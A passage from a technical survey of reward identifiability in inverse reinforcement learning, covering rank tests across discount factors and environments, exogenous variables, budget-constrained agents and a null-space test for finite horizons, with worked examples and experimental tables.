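$$A=\begin{pmatrix}I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_1}&I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_1}\\\vdots&\vdots\\I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_m}&I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_m}\end{pmatrix}.$$

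A pair $(w_1,w_2)$ solves the equations exactly when $A$ sends $(w_1,-w_2)$ to zero. The constant solutions always contribute one dimension to the null space, so the rank is at most $2n-1$. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank equals $2n-1$. For $N$ agents the matrix has $N$ blocks of columns, and the required rank is $Nn-1$.

In the two rooms with stay and move, suppose an impatient person has discount factor 0.5 and a patient person has 0.8. With the two rows for staying above the two for moving,

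$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0&0.2&0\\0&0.5&0&0.2\\1&-0.5&1&-0.8\\-0.5&1&-0.8&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

For a vector in the null space, the top two rows make the last two entries −2.5 times the first two. The third row then requires the first two entries to be equal. The null space therefore has dimension 1 and the rank is 3, as required.

The observer can use this to resolve an earlier example. In room 1, the rewards were 0.5 for staying and 1 for moving; in room 2, they were 0 for staying and −0.5 for moving. With $\lambda=1$, the impatient person is equally likely to stay or move in both rooms, as someone with no preferences would be. The patient person leaves room 1 with probability 0.43 (log-odds of −0.3) and room 2 with probability 0.57 (log-odds of 0.3).

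Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the unknown gaps in soft value between room 1 and room 2 for the impatient and the patient person. The identity for $\lambda\log\pi$ gives two expressions for each difference in reward, one per person:

$$r(1,\text{stay})-r(2,\text{stay})=0.5\,d_1=0.3+0.2\,d_2,$$
$$r(1,\text{move})-r(1,\text{stay})=0.5\,d_1=-0.3+0.8\,d_2.$$

Hence $d_1=d_2=1$, and both differences are 0.5. The impatient person is equally likely to move or stay in room 2, so $r(2,\text{move})-r(2,\text{stay})=-0.5\,d_1=-0.5$. The reward is now known up to a constant.

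Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random problems with 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was $35=2\cdot18-1$ every time. This is a weak test, because a rank usually falls short only when the environment has some special structure, which random matrices lack. A better test used a grid with 100 cells and four directions of movement. Both agents had a discount factor of 0.9, but their moves went to a random neighbouring cell with probability 0.4 for one agent and 0.2 for the other. The reward included a different penalty for each direction, from 0 for up to 30 for right. The pair passed the rank test, and the recovered reward matched the true one up to a constant.

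### Two discount factors in one environment

If both agents face the same transition probabilities $P_a$, the equations for a hidden change simplify to

$$w_1-w_2=P_au\quad\text{for every }a,\qquad u=\gamma_1w_1-\gamma_2w_2.$$

So the expected next value of $u$ must not depend on the action. Rolland and colleagues show that the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix formed by stacking $P_{a_1}-P_{a_2},\dots,P_{a_1}-P_{a_m}$ has rank $n-1$. At that rank, $u$ has to be constant. Then $w_1-w_2$ is the same constant, and the two equations together make $w_1$ and $w_2$ constant. At a lower rank, there is a non-constant $u$ for which $P_au$ equals the same vector $z$ for every action. Setting

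$$w_1=\frac{u-\gamma_2z}{\gamma_1-\gamma_2},\qquad w_2=\frac{u-\gamma_1z}{\gamma_1-\gamma_2}$$

then gives a hidden change that is not constant.

The size of the two discount factors therefore makes no difference as long as they are unequal. In the two rooms, staying has the identity matrix and moving swaps the rooms, so the difference is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

which has rank 1, as required.

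The three-state example of Cao and colleagues fails the test. Its actions differ only at A, where the agent chooses between B and C, so the matrix has a single non-zero row and its rank is 1 instead of 2. With discount factor 0, an agent that earns 3 for each decision at B, 2 at C and nothing at A chooses B and C with equal probability. With discount factor 0.5, cycling between A and B forever is worth $1.5/(1-0.25)=2$, and cycling through A, C and B forever is worth $1.75/(1-0.125)=2$. The agent again chooses B and C with equal probability, so neither policy distinguishes this reward from a reward of zero.

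### Rewards that depend only on the state

The same rank condition determines when one agent is enough to identify a reward that does not depend on the action. Two such rewards differ by a shaping change $w-\gamma P_aw$ that is the same for every action, so $P_aw$ must be too. If the stacked differences have rank $n-1$, only constant $w$ satisfy this.

The data can sometimes contradict the assumption that the reward depends only on the state. By a theorem of Cao and colleagues, a state-only reward fits a policy exactly when some vector $v$ satisfies $\lambda(\log\pi(a)-\log\pi(a_0))=\gamma(P_a-P_{a_0})v$ for every action $a$, where $a_0$ is any reference action. In the two rooms, the log-odds of leaving room 1 and of leaving room 2 must therefore add up to zero.

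An observer can wrongly assume that the reward depends only on the state and still explain the patient person's behaviour perfectly. The patient person's log-odds are −0.3 and 0.3, so this observer will conclude that a decision in room 1 is worth 0.375 more than one in room 2, whatever the action. For the impatient person, this reward predicts a 0.45 probability of leaving room 1, but the true probability is 0.5.

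Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had earlier used state-only rewards to get predictions that still hold when the environment changes. Their algorithm, AIRL, trains a reward together with a separate shaping term, so that the reward does not have to include the shaping. They learned a reward from a simulated four-legged "ant" running forwards, then disabled two of its legs and trained a new policy on that reward. The ant learned to crawl with its hind legs and scored 130.3. A policy copied from the undamaged ant scored −58.8, and one trained on the true reward scored 315.5.

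Their theoretical guarantee requires a *decomposability* condition. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state, and the condition holds if a chain of links connects every pair of states. The proof relies on the claim that if a shaping change is the same for every action, the potential must be equal at all possible next states. This is true in a deterministic environment, but with random transitions only the *expected* potential has to be the same for every action.

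Cao and colleagues point out that Fu and colleagues do not state the role of actions precisely, and that on some readings the result is false. If there is only one action and it can lead anywhere, all the states are linked, but the agent never makes a choice, so the observer learns nothing. Cao and colleagues restate the condition and prove that it is necessary and sufficient when transitions are deterministic or when the actions vary enough to meet the rank requirement of their Corollary 2. In the deterministic case, each non-zero row of $P_a-P_{a'}$ has a 1 for one possible next state and a −1 for another, so the matrix has rank $n-1$ exactly when the links connect all the states. In the three-state example, B and C are linked through A, but A is linked to nothing because the agent can reach it only from B, which leads nowhere else.

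*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes another replacement for AIRL, the condition that $P-I$ should have rank $n-1$, where $P$ is the matrix of transition probabilities between states. As a general test of identifiability, this condition has the same weakness, since the one-action environment passes it.

State-only rewards are a special case of rewards built from known features. Suppose the observer knows that $r(s,a)$ is a weighted sum of $d$ linearly independent features but doesn't know the weights. A hidden change must then also be a weighted sum of the features, which rules out many candidates. Rolland and colleagues add $d$ columns to their matrix for the weights, and rows that force the reward to fit the features. If some weighted sum of the features is a nonzero constant, the required rank is $2n+d-1$. Otherwise it is $2n+d$, and a matrix of that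 rank lets the observer recover the reward exactly, because the features cannot express the reward plus a nonzero constant.

### Variables the agent cannot influence

Suppose the mouse's maze is sometimes warm and sometimes cold, and the mouse cannot affect the temperature. A bonus for every decision made while it is warm adds the same expected total to every policy, so we cannot infer the bonus from the mouse's behaviour. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never identifiable when the state includes such an *exogenous* variable, one whose next value depends only on its current value. Observing more agents does not help, even if the temperature follows a different pattern for each. The argument also applies to finite horizons.

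Periodic environments are an example of this. On the chessboard-like grid without self-transitions, the colour of the agent's square is an exogenous variable, so observing more agents on such grids cannot reveal a bonus for black squares.

The missing information does not matter as long as the agent cannot control the variable. But if someone gives the mouse a heater, the observer needs to know how much the mouse likes warmth.

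Rolland and colleagues tested an investment model from finance, in which a firm decides how much to invest given its capital and productivity. Productivity changes randomly, regardless of what the firm does. Capital and productivity each have 20 levels, which gives 400 states, and the firm has 20 actions. For two firms whose productivity shocks had standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04, the rank was 552, short of the 799 needed.

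The null space therefore has dimension $800-552=248$. Bonuses that depend only on productivity account for 20 of these dimensions, one per level. The other 228 probably arise because the two environments are so similar, differing only in the size of the shocks.

Rolland and colleagues then assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of three known features, namely the firm's output, its capital after depreciation and its investment. The rank rose to $803=2\cdot400+3$, which is enough for exact recovery. This result depends largely on the assumption, which replaces 8,000 unknown rewards with three unknown weights. An observer who chose the wrong features would not recover the true reward.

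### Predicting behaviour in a third environment

An observer who only wants to predict behaviour in one particular new environment needs less than the full reward. It is enough that every change hidden from the observed agents would also be hidden from an agent in the new environment. Let $A_{12}$ be the matrix for the two observed agents, and $A_{123}$ the matrix for all three. Theorem 11 of Rolland and colleagues gives the condition

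$$\operatorname{rank}A_{12}=\operatorname{rank}A_{123}-n.$$

A third agent always adds $n$ unknowns, its soft values. If the rank increases by exactly $n$, the new equations determine those values but do not constrain the reward further, so any reward that fits the two observed agents predicts the third correctly. If the rank increases by more than $n$, some reward fits both observed agents but predicts the third incorrectly.

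The three-state example shows how this can fail. The reward of 3 at B and 2 at C fits agents with discount factors 0 and 0.5 who have no preferences. With discount factor 0.8, going round A, C, B is worth about 7.2 and going back and forth between A and B about 6.7. The observer would therefore predict that the agent goes to C with probability 0.56, when an indifferent agent does so with probability 0.5. Observing this third agent would remove the ambiguity, because each discount factor gives one equation, which sets the values of the two loops equal, and here only constant rewards satisfy all three.

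Rolland and colleagues also find that two discount factors are enough to predict behaviour at any other if one action's transition matrix commutes with all the others. This means that taking that action before or after any other makes no difference. An action that leaves every state unchanged qualifies, because its matrix is the identity.

The investment model passes the test for a third firm whose shocks have a standard deviation of 0.6, even though the reward is far from identifiable. Rolland and colleagues also tried a grid with wind, where the state records the agent's cell and one of four wind directions. The wind is exogenous, so the reward is never identifiable, but observing four agents under different wind patterns was enough to predict behaviour under any other pattern. Rolland and colleagues conjecture that the number of agents needed depends on the number of wind directions. This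 is plausible, because any distribution over four directions is a linear combination of four linearly independent ones.

The rank test is pass or fail, and two environments can pass it while being too similar to be useful in practice. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore measure the angles between the spaces of reward changes that each agent's behavior does not reveal. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two grids with the same features but different layouts. A reward taught in the first works in both, but teaching only in the second leaves an ambiguity that can cause failures in the first. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) applies a rank condition for exact recovery to games. When the condition fails, the goal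 becomes a reward that approximately predicts the other player's best responses.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the observer choose the environments, for agents with a fixed number of decisions. The observer tries each available environment in turn, then repeatedly picks the one expected to add the most information. For environments in the available set, the guaranteed upper bound on the loss from using the inferred reward shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. For an environment outside the set, there is an extra error that more demonstrations cannot remove, unless the set reveals every part of the reward that matters there. This result is a quantitative counterpart of Theorem 11.

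In an experiment with 100 random mazes, a version that skipped the initial round did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose mazes where the agent could not reach any of the goals. When such a maze is open, the agent wanders evenly, so the observer can infer that all the non-goal cells are worth the same. Amin and Singh's experimenter similarly learns about two rooms by locking the third.

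### Remaining decisions as extra agents

With a fixed number of decisions, a single agent can do the work of several. Suppose the agent may start in any state and can be in any state at each decision. A hidden change $k$ must then satisfy

$$k(\cdot,a)=D_t-\gamma P_aD_{t+1}\qquad\text{for }t=0,\dots,T-1,$$

with $D_T=0$, as before. At the last decision this becomes $k=D_{T-1}$, the same equation as for an agent with discount factor 0. Each earlier decision adds $n$ unknowns and $mn$ equations, just as another agent would.

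With two decisions, $k=D_1$, and $P_aD_1$ must be the same for every action. So the reward is strongly identifiable exactly when the stacked differences $P_{a_1}-P_{a_i}$ have rank $n-1$. The same condition applies to two agents with different discount factors and to one agent with a state-only reward.

The three-state example fails this test with two decisions, as it did with two discount factors, because the choice at A with two decisions left implies only that $k(B)=k(C)$. With three decisions left, the totals over the two decisions that follow must also be equal, so $k(B)+\gamma k(A)=k(C)+\gamma k(B)$. Together these give $k(A)=k(B)$, so the change is constant. Three decisions are therefore enough, as three discount factors were.

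The earlier count of five decisions for this example applies to an agent that always starts at A. Such an agent cannot be in every state at every time, so some of the equations are missing. An infinite-horizon agent avoids this problem if it can eventually reach every state, because its policy does not change over time.

The observer of an infinite horizon, however, has to assume that different agents have the same reward. With many actions the data can contradict this assumption, because the $mn$ equations have only $2n$ unknowns and will usually be inconsistent if the rewards differ. With two actions and a matrix of rank $2n-1$, only one equation is left over as a check. The finite-horizon observer has to assume that one agent's reward stays the same from the first decision to the last.

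## Safety constraints and other regularisers (2023)

The results so far assume that the agent may use any policy, and most assume that its preference for randomness is measured by entropy. Many real agents face constraints. For example, a driver who loves speed but keeps to a fuel budget may drive exactly like someone who doesn't care about speed, so an observer can't tell which of them loves speed. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which rewards fit the behaviour of constrained agents on an infinite horizon. Their result also covers regularisers other than entropy.

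### Agents with a budget

A constrained MDP is an MDP with one or more cost functions $\Psi_i(s,a)$, each with a budget $b_i$. The agent maximises its usual objective, subject to

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Psi_i(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le b_i\quad\text{for every }i.$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ turns the discounted sum into a weighted average. If the cost is 1 in dangerous states and 0 elsewhere, a budget of 0.02 lets the agent spend up to 2% of its discounted time in them. The limit applies to the average over runs, so a single run may exceed it.

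In terms of the policy this is a difficult problem, because the time an agent spends in a state depends on products of its earlier choice probabilities. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore describe behaviour by the state-action occupancy measure,

$$\mu(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

This is the occupancy vector split up by action and rescaled so that its entries add up to 1. Expected reward and expected cost are now linear, since they are just $\sum r(s,a)\mu(s,a)$ and $\sum\Psi_i(s,a)\mu(s,a)$. A non-negative vector $\mu$ corresponds to some policy exactly when it satisfies one linear flow constraint per state,

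$$\sum_a\mu(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\nu_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,\mu(s',a'),$$

where $\nu_0$ is the distribution of the start state. The left side is the time spent in $s$, and the right side is the time that flows into it.

In the example of two rooms with actions stay and move, suppose $\gamma=0.5$ and the agent starts in room 1. If it always chooses stay and move with equal probability, then $\mu=(0.375,0.375,0.125,0.125)$, in the order (1, stay), (1, move), (2, stay), (2, move). The constraint for room 2 is $0.25=0.5\,(0.375+0.125)$. Dividing each entry of $\mu$ by the total for its room recovers the policy, which assigns probability one half to each action in both rooms.

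The regulariser becomes a function $f(\mu)$, the average over visited states of some convex penalty on the choice probabilities. For the entropy-regularised agent, the penalty is $-\lambda\mathcal H$. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that $f$ is convex whenever the penalty is convex, and strictly convex whenever the penalty is strictly convex. The claim about strict convexity requires the flow constraints, which their proof leaves out. Doubling $\mu$ doubles $f$, so $f$ can't be strictly convex over all non-negative vectors. The claim is true for vectors that satisfy the flow constraints, because any two different ones must have different choice probabilities in some state that both visit.

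The agent's problem is now to maximise a concave function, $r^\top\mu-f(\mu)$, over a region with flat sides.

### The full set of rewards

At the best $\mu$, no small permitted shift increases the objective, whose gradient is $r-\nabla f(\mu)$. By a standard result in optimisation, this holds exactly when the gradient is a weighted sum of the constraints' coefficient vectors. Equality constraints may have any weight. Inequality constraints may be included only if they are active, meaning that they hold with equality, and their weights must be non-negative.

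The equality constraints are the flow constraints. If the constraint for each state $s$ has weight $\eta(s)$, the weighted sum of the constraints at the pair $(s,a)$ is $\eta(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\eta(s')\mid s,a]$, which is potential shaping with $\eta$ as the potential. The shaping ambiguity therefore comes from the flow constraints.

Theorem 4.5 of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour puts the pieces together. An occupancy measure $\mu$ that respects the budgets is optimal for $r$ if and only if

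$$r\in\partial f(\mu)+\mathcal U+\mathcal C(\mu)+\mathcal E(\mu).$$

The plus signs mean that $r$ is a sum of one vector from each set:

| Set | Vectors in it | When it matters |
|---|---|---|
| $\partial f(\mu)$ | the gradient of the regulariser (all subgradients if $f$ has a kink) | always |
| $\mathcal U$ | potential shaping with any potential | always |
| $\mathcal C(\mu)$ | sums of non-negative multiples of the costs $\Psi_i$ | when the agent uses up budget $i$ exactly |
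| $\mathcal E(\mu)$ | any reductions in $r(s,a)$ | when the agent never takes $a$ in $s$ |

The theorem assumes a form of Slater's condition, which in the proofs means that some policy visits every state-action pair and stays strictly under every budget. Under this assumption, an active budget always enlarges the set of rewards. If $\Psi_i$ were a shaping vector, every policy would have the same cost, strictly under budget, so the budget could not be active.

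Two earlier results follow as special cases. For entropy with more than one state, $\nabla f(\mu)$ is $\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)$. Without active budgets, the last two sets contain only zero, which leaves the formula of Cao and colleagues with $\eta$ as the soft value. If the agent has no regulariser and no budgets, then $f=0$ and its reward is a shaping vector minus a non-negative amount for each action it doesn't take. The potential is the value of the agent's policy, and no other action can do better, as Ng and Russell required in 2000.

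### A cap on one action

An example with one state, two actions, $\lambda=1$ and rewards 0 and 1 illustrates the effect of a budget. Without a budget, the agent takes the second action with probability $e/(1+e)\approx0.73$. The observer recovers the reward gap by computing $\log(0.73/0.27)\approx1$.

Now suppose that the agent may take the second action at most half the time. It would like to take it more often, so it takes each action with probability 0.5. Agents with a gap of 5 or 0 would do the same, although the one with a gap of 0 has no wish to exceed the cap. Only an agent that prefers the first action would take the second less than half the time. Every gap of zero or more therefore fits the same behaviour. In the theorem's terms, the active cap contributes all non-negative multiples of $(0,1)$.

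The observer still learns a lower bound on the reward gap. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use rewards of 0 and 2 and cap the probability of the second action at 0.75. An unconstrained agent would choose that action with probability 0.88, but the constrained agent stops at 0.75, so the observer can conclude that the gap is at least $\log3\approx1.10$. A cap of 0.9 would not bind, and the observer would recover the gap of 2 exactly.

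An observer who doesn't know about the cap of 0.5 will conclude that the gap is 0. More generally, with a strictly convex regulariser, an agent with reward $r$ and budgets behaves like an agent with no budgets and reward $r-\sum_i\xi_i\Psi_i$, where $\xi_i\ge0$ is the penalty per unit of cost $i$. Here the penalty is 1, which cancels the whole advantage of the second action. The inferred reward predicts the agent's behaviour perfectly while the cap is in place. If someone lifts the cap, the agent chooses the second action with probability 0.73, but the inferred reward still predicts 0.5.

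Without a regulariser, even this equivalence fails. Suppose two actions have rewards 0 and 1, and the second is capped at 75% of the time. An agent that only maximises reward takes the second action exactly 75% of the time. The correct Lagrange multiplier is again 1, but subtracting it from the second action's reward makes both actions worth 0, so every policy is optimal, including those that break the cap.

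With more states, the budget adds ambiguity beyond potential shaping. Suppose that the agent in the two rooms may spend at most a quarter of its discounted time in room 2, again with $\gamma=0.5$, $\lambda=1$ and a start in room 1. An indifferent agent spends a quarter of its discounted time there. So does an agent that earns 1 for each decision in room 2, because the budget's Lagrange multiplier of 1 cancels this reward. Both agents choose evenly in both rooms, although without the budget the second would leave room 1 with probability 0.62. Their rewards do not differ by potential shaping, so an observer who expected only shaping ambiguity would miss the difference.

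### When the agent drops an action

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe identification up to potential shaping as a consequence of entropy regularisation. The result depends on how steep the gradient of entropy becomes as the probability of an action falls towards zero. In that limit $\lambda\log\pi$ falls to minus infinity, so no finite reward can make the agent give up an action completely, and the set $\mathcal E(\mu)$ contains only zero. Their Corollary 4.10 extends the result to any differentiable regulariser whose gradient grows without limit at the edge of the set of occupancy measures. One example is relative entropy, which penalises departures from a reference policy instead of from uniform choice.

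Other regularisers lack this property. Suppose the entropy term in the one-state problem is replaced by the penalty $\tfrac12(p^2+(1-p)^2)$, where $p$ is the probability of the second action. Up to a constant, this penalty is the negative of the sparse Tsallis entropy, which researchers use to get policies that give bad actions zero probability. For a reward gap $\Delta$ between −1 and 1, setting the derivative to zero gives $p=(1+\Delta)/2$. A gap of 0.5 gives $p=0.75$, from which the observer can recover the gap. But every gap of 1 or more gives $p=1$, so in the paper's example, where the gap is 2, the observer learns only that it is at least 1.

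With a sparse regulariser, the observer can still identify the reward up to shaping if the agent takes every action in every state and no budget binds. Each action that the agent drops replaces an equation with an inequality.

### What transfer requires

An observer can predict the agent's behaviour under new conditions only if all the rewards that fit its old behaviour lead to the same new behaviour. Theorem 4.12 gives the condition for this when the agent's regulariser is steep and strictly convex. The fitting rewards lead to the same behaviour for all budgets and all transition probabilities in a neighbourhood of the original ones, however small, if and only if they differ from the true reward by constants.

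One direction is obvious, because adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour. For the other, the proof first raises the budgets until none of them binds. Two rewards that agree in some environment must then differ by a shaping change for that environment. The last step is to find two nearby environments whose only shared shaping changes are constants. Rolland and colleagues test this condition by checking for rank $2n-1$.

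Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour begin with two simple environments that pass this test for any number of states. In one, the first action keeps the agent in place and the second moves it one place along a line. In the other, the actions swap roles. The proof then mixes a small share of these environments into the original transition probabilities. A certain determinant, which is a polynomial in the share, is non-zero when the pair passes the test. Because it is non-zero at a share of 100%, it can be zero at only finitely many shares, so the pair passes at arbitrarily small shares. The same argument shows that passing pairs are dense among all pairs of environments, which fits what Rolland and colleagues found in random problems.

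The theorem requires exact agreement, but a small mismatch may cause only a small error. For example, the agent in the two rooms with rewards 0.5, 1, 0 and −0.5 chooses evenly between its actions when $\gamma=0.5$ and $\lambda=1$. If each action has the opposite effect with a small probability $\varepsilon$, the soft values of the rooms still differ by 1 and the log-odds of leaving room 1 become exactly $\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon=0.01$, the agent leaves with probability 0.5025, while an observer who believed it indifferent would predict 0.5. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2024 paper on transferability addresses how large such errors can become.

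With two or more states, one agent never reveals an unrestricted reward up to a constant, so for this kind of transfer the observer has to assume something about the reward. Suppose it is a weighted sum of known features, which form the columns of a matrix $\Phi$. Let $S$ be the matrix that stacks the blocks $I-\gamma P_a$ for all actions, so that its columns span the shaping changes, and let $\Psi$ hold the costs. Proposition 4.14 guarantees that the observer recovers the reward exactly if

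$$\operatorname{rank}[\Phi,S,\Psi]=\operatorname{rank}\Phi+\operatorname{rank}[S,\Psi].$$

The condition means that no non-zero combination of features is also a combination of shaping changes and costs. Constants count as shaping changes, so the features must also be unable to express a non-zero constant reward, which is why nothing remains undetermined.

In the two rooms with a budget on room 2, the reward space has four dimensions. Shaping takes up two and the cost vector $(0,0,1,1)$ a third, leaving one for a feature. If the observer knows that the agent cares only about the effort of moving, the feature is $(0,1,0,1)$. The combined rank is 4, and the observer can recover the value of this effort even while the budget binds. If the feature is instead a liking for room 2, it equals the cost vector and the test fails.

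The condition is easy to check when the transition probabilities and costs are known, and it doesn't require the policy or the size of the budgets. But it is sufficient, not necessary, because it treats every budget as active and ignores that active budgets hide changes in only one direction. For example, with a generous budget on room 2, the observer could recover the liking for room 2 exactly even though the test fails.

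### The gridworld experiment

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested this on a grid of 36 cells with four directions of movement. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends in a random neighbouring cell. The agent earns 0.5 per step in two cells and nothing elsewhere, and it may spend at most 2% of its discounted time in each of two rectangles.

They inferred the reward from the agent's exact occupancy measure using either 20 features, one for each cell on the edge of the grid, or 36 features, one for every cell. They did this twice with each set, once taking the budgets into account and once ignoring them. The 20 features pass the rank test, but the 36 features must fail it because they can express a constant and both costs.

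The transfer test compares the true agent with an agent that follows the inferred reward, first under the original budgets and then with the budgets lifted. The occupancy error is the sum of the absolute differences between the two agents' occupancy measures, so it can't exceed 2. The value lost is how much worse the second agent does on the true objective.

| Inference | Occupancy error, budgets kept | Value lost, budgets kept | Occupancy error, budgets lifted | Value lost, budgets lifted |
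|---|---|---|---|---|
| With budgets, 20 features | 9.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| With budgets, 36 features | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.021 | 0.0017 |
| Ignoring budgets, 20 features | 0.095 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Ignoring budgets, 36 features | 0.0093 | 0.010 | 0.28 | 0.59 |

The first row matches the proposition's prediction. The second row, which fails the test, has a perfect fit under the old budgets but a visible error without them. That error is small. In this grid, it mattered much more whether the observer modelled the budgets at all. Ignoring them with 36 features gave a fairly good fit to the old behaviour but the worst predictions of the new behaviour. In theory this fit should have been perfect, because the 36 features can express the reward minus the price of the rectangles, so the remaining 0.0093 is probably due to incomplete optimisation.

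The paper also gives a guarantee for observers who see only a sample of runs. If the $d$ features are at most 1 in size and the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, $32\log(2d/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ sufficiently long runs are enough to find behaviour within $\varepsilon$ of optimal with probability $1-\delta$. For 20 features, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, this is about 21,400 runs. The guarantee applies to behaviour under the original conditions and does not bound how far the inferred reward is from the true one.

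In a test with 10 to 10,000 runs, the policy error shrank towards zero when the observer modelled the budgets but stayed large otherwise. The error in the reward depended more on how the observer limited the size of the weights. Limiting the sum of their absolute values worked best, probably because it favours rewards with few non-zero weights, and the true reward has only two.

### Budgets with a fixed number of decisions

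As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a constrained version of the finite-horizon tests. The 2026 papers by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour and by Villin and colleagues treat finite horizons, but without budgets. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is about finding safe policies rather than inferring rewards, but it proves that the geometry carries over, since the safe occupancy measures for a fixed number of decisions again form a convex region with flat sides.

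Suppose the environment is strongly identifiable, the costs don't change over time, and the agent discounts them as it does rewards. An entropy-regularised agent with budgets then behaves like one without budgets whose reward is $r-\sum_i\xi_i\Psi_i$. This reward is time-homogeneous too, so the observer can recover it up to a constant by the usual methods. The true reward is therefore the recovered one, plus a constant, plus an unknown non-negative multiple of each cost whose budget binds.

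In the A and B example with two decisions, suppose the agent may make at most 0.5 decisions at B on average. If the reward at B is 1, the agent would move to B at time 0 with probability 0.73 without the limit, but the limit lowers this to 0.5. The observer therefore can't tell whether a decision at B is worth the same as one at A or much more. Raising the limit to one decision would let the observer distinguish these cases.

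All of this assumes that the observer knows the costs. If not, an agent that takes each of two actions half the time may be unconstrained and indifferent between them, or it may prefer the second action but be limited by a constraint to taking it half the time. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) notes that different sets of constraints can explain the same demonstrations, and describes the usual response of looking for the smallest set that makes the demonstrations most likely. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) presents a method for inferring shared constraints together with the preferences of different groups of demonstrators. The method searches for forbidden states among those that no demonstrator visited. This is reasonable if agents give every permitted action some probability,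 but a state may also be missing from the data because it is hard to reach or because the sample is small.

Theorem 4.5 does not cover outright prohibitions, because forbidding an action amounts to giving it a budget of zero, and no policy can take the action and stay strictly under zero. The observer then learns nothing about how good or bad the action is for the agent. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) studies a practical case, in which a person demonstrates a task using a restricted set of actions, which the robot learning from them may not know, and the robot can use actions that were unavailable to the person.

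## A polynomial-time null-space test (Shehab and colleagues, 2024)

For an agent with a fixed number of decisions and no budgets, the tests described so far leave some environments undecided. The graph tests of Kim and colleagues work only when transitions are deterministic. The conditions of Cao and colleagues allow random transitions, but they are inconclusive when some state cannot be reached at the last decision, and checking them as written requires listing every sequence of actions. In July 2024, at the Learning for Dynamics & Control conference, Shehab and colleagues presented a test that gives a yes-or-no answer for every finite environment, in time polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and decisions.

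### Reward and soft values as unknowns

The test starts from the identity for the policy. With zero terminal reward, it reads

$$r(s,a)-V_t(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V_{t+1}(s')=\lambda\log\pi_t(a\mid s),\qquad V_T=0.$$

Cao and colleagues use the last decision to write the reward in terms of $V_{T-1}$, and then chain the earlier equations together along sequences of actions. Shehab and colleagues leave the equations as they are. They treat the $mn$ rewards and all $Tn$ soft values as unknowns, with one linear equation for each time, state and action. In matrix form the system is

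$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}I&-E&\gamma P&&\\ I&&-E&\gamma P&\\ \vdots&&&\ddots&\ddots\\ I&&&&-E\end{pmatrix}}_{\Gamma}\begin{pmatrix}r\\V_0\\V_1\\\vdots\\V_{T-1}\end{pmatrix}=\Xi .$$

Each block row corresponds to one decision and has $mn$ rows. The block $I$ is the identity matrix and picks out the reward. The block $E$ stacks $m$ identity matrices of size $n$ vertically, so it picks out the soft value of the current state for every action. The block $P$ stacks the transition matrices $P_a$ in the same way. The vector $\Xi$ contains the values of $\lambda\log\pi_t(a\mid s)$. The matrix $\Gamma$ has $Tmn$ rows and $Tn+mn$ columns.

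The identity blocks share the same columns because the reward is the same at every decision. *Efficient Reward Identification in Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) uses the same equations for rewards that may change over time. Each decision then has its own reward columns, so the soft values can again be chosen freely.

If the terminal reward $g$ is known, the observer only has to subtract $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[g(s')\mid s,a]$ from the right-side entries for the last decision. An unknown $g$ would add $n$ more columns and introduce the shaping ambiguity.

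The A and B example, with two decisions, a start at A and $\gamma=1$, is small enough to write out. The agent can be at A at time 0 and in either place at time 1, which leaves six equations. In the column order r(A, stay), r(A, move), r(B, stay), r(B, move), $V_0(A)$, $V_0(B)$, $V_1(A)$, $V_1(B)$, the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0&-1&0&1&0\\0&1&0&0&-1&0&0&1\\1&0&0&0&0&0&-1&0\\0&1&0&0&0&0&-1&0\\0&0&1&0&0&0&0&-1\\0&0&0&1&0&0&0&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

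The top row is the equation for staying at A at time 0. With the true reward of 1 for each decision at B and $\lambda=1$, its left side is $0-2.006+0.693=-1.313$, which is the logarithm of the observed probability 0.269.

Every solution of the linear system gives a reward together with its true soft values, even though the system doesn't include the non-linear formula for those values. If $r$ and $V_t$ satisfy the linear equations, then $e^{(Q_t(s,a)-V_t(s))/\lambda}$ equals the observed probability of each action. These probabilities add up to one in every state, so $V_t(s)$ must equal the value given by the formula.

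### Which policies a fixed reward can produce

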